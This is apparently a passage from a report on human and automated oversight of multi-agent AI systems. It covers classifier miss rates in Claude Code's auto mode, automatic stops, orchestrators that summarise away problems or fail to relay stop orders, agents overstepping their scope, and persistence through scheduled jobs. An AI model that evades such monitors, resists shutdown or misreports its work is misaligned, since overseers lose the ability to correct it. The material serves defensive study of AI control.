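| B | Which names to expect for which customers | Tests that expect every name to change | Correct and rerun the tests |
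| C | Which customers to skip and which to restore | 1,200 records | Write the old names back |
| D | Which customers not to email | 540 drafts and 60 sent emails | Delete the drafts and send 60 corrections |

The manager might at first overlook A and the orchestrator. If A's code rejects the old plan names, 3,000 customers could have trouble after the release even though C and D did everything right. If the orchestrator keeps the old list, it may treat the 3,000 unconverted records as unfinished work and start another agent to convert them.

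If D gets the message a minute before C, D stops writing to the 3,000 customers while C converts three more batches and adds about 180 wrong records. Those customers have a new plan name and no email about it, which is confusing, but C can restore the records. If C gets the message first, it starts restoring the old names while D keeps working through its drafts. D could send the remaining 9,000 emails in that minute, 540 of them wrong, and nobody can recall them.

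So the manager should tell D first, even though the change concerns the database. More generally, the manager should pause the agents whose next actions are irreversible, then tell everyone, have finished work corrected, and finally release the held actions. The manager could also number each list. If every email includes the number of the list it is based on, the mail tool can reject any email based on list 1, even one from an agent that never received the message.

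*Apodex 1.1* (Apodex, 2026) describes an agent system designed to take new instructions in the middle of a task. Its lead agent keeps a shared task board that records which tasks depend on which. A new message can reach the lead agent before all its sub-agents have reported back. The lead agent then updates the affected tasks, marks the work that depended on them as invalid, and notifies the active sub-agents, while unaffected work continues. The system confirms delivery only once the message is part of the input to the lead agent's model.

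This design addresses the right problems, but it relies on the board showing every dependency, and A's assumption about plan names may exist only in its code. The confirmation covers only the lead agent, so the manager still needs to know whether C and D have received the change and acted on it. Apodex trained its model on examples of clarifications, corrections and changed priorities, but its description of the design doesn't show how often the right sub-agents change what they are doing.

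### When it is better to wait

Research on robot swarms gives the manager a reason to wait before sending another correction, even after seeing that C and D disagree about the list. A swarm can do better for a while if its operator leaves it alone, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it.

In 2012, Phillip Walker and colleagues had people steer a simulated swarm of robots to search for targets, sometimes with a delay in communication. Robots in a swarm coordinate with their neighbours, so the group needs time to settle after a command. If the operator sends the next command before the group has settled, the result can be worse than if the operator had waited. Walker and colleagues found evidence of this benefit from waiting, which they called "neglect benevolence".

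Something similar can happen in the release. Suppose A is renaming a database field in 30 files and has finished 15 when B reports 40 failed tests. The manager tells B to change the tests so that they accept both names. Four minutes later, A finishes the last file. The original tests would now have passed, so someone has to undo B's change. Waiting would have been better because the rename was going well and the tests failed only because it was unfinished.

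This reasoning applies only if the agents are on course to resolve the problem themselves and the delay does little damage. It doesn't apply to C's work on the closed accounts, which gets worse with every batch, or to D's mailing. It is also only an analogy with swarm robots, which follow fixed rules that tend to bring the group back into order, whereas language-model agents may keep disagreeing or agree on the wrong list. Zhang and colleagues' results offer some separate support for sending fewer, more complete corrections, since their models did worse as the number of replaced instructions grew.

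The manager can limit the risk of waiting by first holding D's emails and then deciding what to wait for. After a change to the list, the manager could wait for each agent to confirm and for the number of fixed-contract customers with a new plan name in the database to reach zero. If that number isn't falling after five minutes, the agents aren't adjusting to the change and the manager should step in.

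### What tests of one agent leave out

In the single-agent tests, the software delivers each message once, at a chosen moment, to the only agent that needs it. The messages are accurate, and a script or another model usually writes them. A real manager may not know which agents to tell, or may write a correction that is wrong. The tests also can't show how much damage one agent does if it changes course later than another.

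Some interruptions add a separate task without changing the original one. The manager might ask C to fix one urgent customer record and then go back to the conversion. C would have to remember where it stopped and notice anything that had changed in the meantime. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this with agents that navigate a physical space. According to the paper, InterruptBench covers changes to the current request but not cases where the agent must do another task and then resume the first.

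A test for groups could extend the method of Huang and colleagues. Researchers would save the state of all four agents and the database, then start several runs from that point. In different runs, they would send the new customer list to everyone at once, to C first, to D first, or only to the orchestrator. They would count the wrong records and emails in each run and measure how long it took for every agent to be working from the new list. They should also delay the message by a few minutes in some runs to see whether neglect benevolence occurs in groups of language-model agents.

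## How much of the watching and stopping can be left to software?

Software can repeat a check thousands of times without getting tired, but a fixed rule catches only the problems someone has anticipated. In the release, nobody has told C, or the software around it, to leave closed accounts alone. An AI model can sometimes recognise a problem nobody wrote a rule for, but it also makes mistakes.

### Fixed limits

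A fixed limit needs no judgement while the agents run, because the harness, the database or the mail tool simply refuses anything beyond it. The manager could set these five before the release:

| Limit | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| C may run for 30 minutes | A script stuck waiting for the database | The closed accounts, since C needs only 17 minutes for all 50,000 records |
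| B may spend $50 | Tests that repeat endlessly | Any mistake that costs little |
| C may change only active accounts | The closed accounts | A wrong plan name on an active account |
| The orchestrator may start four sub-agents in total | A replacement for C after the manager has cancelled it | Mistakes by the original four |
| D may send 100 emails an hour | Most of a wrong mailing | The first 100 emails |

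Only the third limit prevents C's mistake, and only if someone thinks of closed accounts in advance. The limit on emails helps even with errors nobody has anticipated.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to enforce such limits in software instead of writing them into an agent's instructions. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Separate hardware blocks anything beyond that. Luo and Leon-Garcia also propose limiting how a group of agents can change during a run, so that control doesn't depend on any agent restraining itself.

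### Automatic stops

An automatic stop responds to a pattern, such as repeated errors or attempts to open forbidden files. IMDA recommends deciding beforehand what each alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one halts the agent until a person has looked at the alert. If nobody can be reached, the software should refuse the action.

In the release, a rule like this would stop B after it had repeated the same failing test 50 times. It wouldn't stop C, whose batches all succeed, so the software has to check the result of C's work. After every batch, it could look for closed accounts with a new plan name and stop C if it finds any, which would limit the damage to 1,000 records.

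Comparing totals could catch the mistake even if nobody had thought of closed accounts. If the billing system lists 46,000 paying customers and C's list has 50,000, the software can hold C before the first batch and prompt the manager to explain the difference.

Automatic stops can also do harm. A rule that stops every agent when tests fail would have stopped A with the database field renamed in only half of its files. Limits on individual agents can miss a problem across the group. If a rule stops an agent at its twentieth failed call, 20 agents can make 19 failed calls each, or 380 in total, without triggering it.

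### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model handles most approval requests in place of a person. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

An action goes through up to three stages:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
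2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them through version control.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents. It first gives a quick answer that leans towards blocking. If that answer is "block", the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

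Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier then applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion, and checks whether the user authorised the specific action.

A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

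In the release, A's edits would run without a check. C's script would go to the classifier, which might well block it if the manager hadn't mentioned changing a live database. But if the manager had asked for the customer records to be converted, the classifier probably wouldn't block the script for including the closed accounts.

The manager also can't give D a stricter permission mode than the rest of the session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a main session in auto mode overrides a sub-agent's own permission mode. The manager could instead put a gate in front of the mail tool, outside the agent software, or add a "hard deny" rule. Auto mode never overrides a "hard deny" rule, so the manager would then have to send the mailing personally or leave auto mode.

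### How often auto mode is wrong

The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's original description of auto mode. The last two come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

| Test | Actions | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real cases of agents going beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | – |
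| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | – |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for the release, because C is also trying to help and goes too far. But it comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

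In the August study, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

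Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. The study suggests that a tired person would add little as a backup to auto mode. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a release manager would be.

### What a miss rate means over thousands of actions

*Illustration 9.* Suppose a group of agents attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, auto mode blocks 8.3 of the ten on average and lets 1.7 through. If it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, it raises 40 false alarms, and only about one in six of the actions it blocks is dangerous.

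Four agents that each act every 20 seconds would take almost 14 hours to reach 10,000 actions, while 20 agents would take less than three. The miss rate stays the same, but the dangerous actions arrive five times as fast. If *m* is the miss rate and *d* is the number of dangerous actions, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*d*

| Dangerous actions | Miss rate 7% | Miss rate 11% | Miss rate 17% |
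|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| 5 | 30% | 44% | 61% |
| 10 | 52% | 69% | 84% |
| 20 | 77% | 90% | 98% |

The formula assumes that the classifier's decisions are independent. Its decisions on C's batches aren't, because C sends almost the same command 50 times, and a classifier that allows the first will probably allow the rest. The same applies when several sub-agents follow one wrong instruction. In these cases the chance of at least one miss is lower than in the table, but a classifier that misses one command is more likely to miss them all.

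### Rules that nobody has stated

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test with vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files.

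While the agents worked, the approvers let through 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The researchers then had the approvers judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the permitted scope.

| Approver | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
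| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. Its approver missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions, so the percentages are only rough. The effect of stating the scope is much larger than that variation.

The approvers had little chance of catching most of the 143 out-of-scope actions, because 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which counts as a block. That model also blocked far more harmless actions.

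This is close to C's situation, since the manager never said that closed accounts were out of bounds. One sentence about them might have prevented the problem. When the agents repeated 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the scope from the answer key, which a manager doesn't have. A manager may not think of closed accounts until C has reached them.

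The approver also needs to know which accounts are closed. If C's command lists only customer numbers, a classifier that can't read tool results has no way to tell. In a separate comparison of nine models, approvers with a clear rule missed 60% of out-of-scope commands that identified jobs only by number. When they could also see the tool results, they missed 4%. Without a clear rule, seeing the tool results didn't reduce misses overall. That may be why Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. The manager can avoid the problem by telling C to select accounts by status in the command itself.

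### The orchestrator as the only channel

An orchestrator has more information than a classifier that judges one action at a time. It has the overall plan and the reports from all four sub-agents, so it could detect that D's emails name a plan that doesn't exist in A's code. But it also wrote C's instructions. If it wrongly interpreted "customers" to include people with closed accounts, it would treat C's report of 50,000 converted records as a success.

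The manager has the same problem if they talk only to the orchestrator. C might report that 4,000 of the records belonged to closed accounts, and the orchestrator might shorten this to "all customers converted". IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, mainly to keep unintended instructions from spreading. A message with a field for the number of records changed in each account status would also make it harder for the orchestrator to leave the 4,000 closed-account records out of its summary.

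Auto mode checks work when the orchestrator delegates it to a sub-agent and when the sub-agent returns it. Anthropic added the first check because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it were the user's message. If the orchestrator tells sub-agent C to convert every account, the classifier that monitors C would classify each batch as authorised. So before C starts, the classifier compares the instruction with the manager's request and can refuse it. This could catch an orchestrator that adds a task of its own, but probably not one that misreads a vague word such as "customers".

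After C has converted all the records, the classifier reviews everything C did. If it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to C's result. The warning goes to the orchestrator, which may not pass it on to the manager. Anthropic's published error rates don't show how well these two checks work on their own. A separate monitor that compares C's tool calls with the manager's original request and reports directly to the manager would avoid some of these weaknesses but could still misread the request in the same way.

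The orchestrator may also fail to pass on an instruction to stop to its sub-agents. Researchers have found that language models sometimes don't comply with such instructions. This matters more for an orchestrator than for a single agent, because up to 20 sub-agents may keep working.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), before such products existed. They asked what would make an AI system cooperate with people who want to correct it. One of their requirements is that people must still be able to correct or shut down the system even as it creates new systems or modifies itself. An orchestrator that stops on command but leaves C running doesn't meet this requirement. The researchers examined several ways to design an agent's goals to meet all their requirements, but none had been shown to succeed.

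A harness that itself stops every sub-agent meets part of this requirement, whatever the agent's goals are. But it can't stop work that starts elsewhere, such as a nightly script that C schedules on the database server. Auto mode's default rules forbid agents from installing scheduled jobs like this or changing their own permissions, but the classifier can miss those actions too.

### Keeping pace, or losing understanding?

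One view is that only automated oversight can keep up with groups of agents. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. The August study supports this view for routine approvals. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and people got worse as the requests piled up. The study doesn't show that software can decide what an agent should be allowed to do. The approvers that Yang and colleagues tested failed mostly because nobody had told them what was allowed.

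Critics object that automation leaves people responsible for work they no longer understand. IMDA holds organisations and their staff accountable for what agents do, but also warns that employees may forget how to carry out critical processes when the agents fail. Some users of ParallelPilot felt they knew less about the work, though the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker.

But asking people to approve every action doesn't keep them informed either. The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of permission requests. Users evidently have more to say about plans, though the ones they reject aren't necessarily bad.

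The release manager should therefore leave routine approvals to software and spend the time saved on C's plan, including which accounts it covers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That would include C's first batch, and the manager should review D's first mailing just as carefully.

Dayos, a business software company described by IMDA, divides its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scores each type by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Agents handle 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. Agents don't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The regular checks may also help staff stay familiar with work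 they no longer do themselves.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and disregard its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. How far these measures go depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

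The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

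The release would probably fall outside Article 14, because renaming subscription plans isn't a high-risk use. A group of agents that screens job applicants would normally be covered. Suppose one sub-agent ranks the applicants and another sends rejections. Article 14 refers to stopping "the system", but doesn't specify whether that includes a sub-agent run by another company. It also sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't define a safe state for a group. If the ranking agent stops but the other keeps sending rejections, the overseer has stopped only part of the work.

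Singapore's framework is guidance, and covers agents in more detail. It recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, testing agents individually and together, and linking each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also notes that current identity systems have difficulty when agents start sub-agents. It advises halting an agent after a serious alert until a person can assess the alert, but doesn't specify whether the agent's siblings should halt too, or who should confirm that they have. A company can find out how its own system behaves by pressing stop during a trial run and checking whether any rejections still go out.
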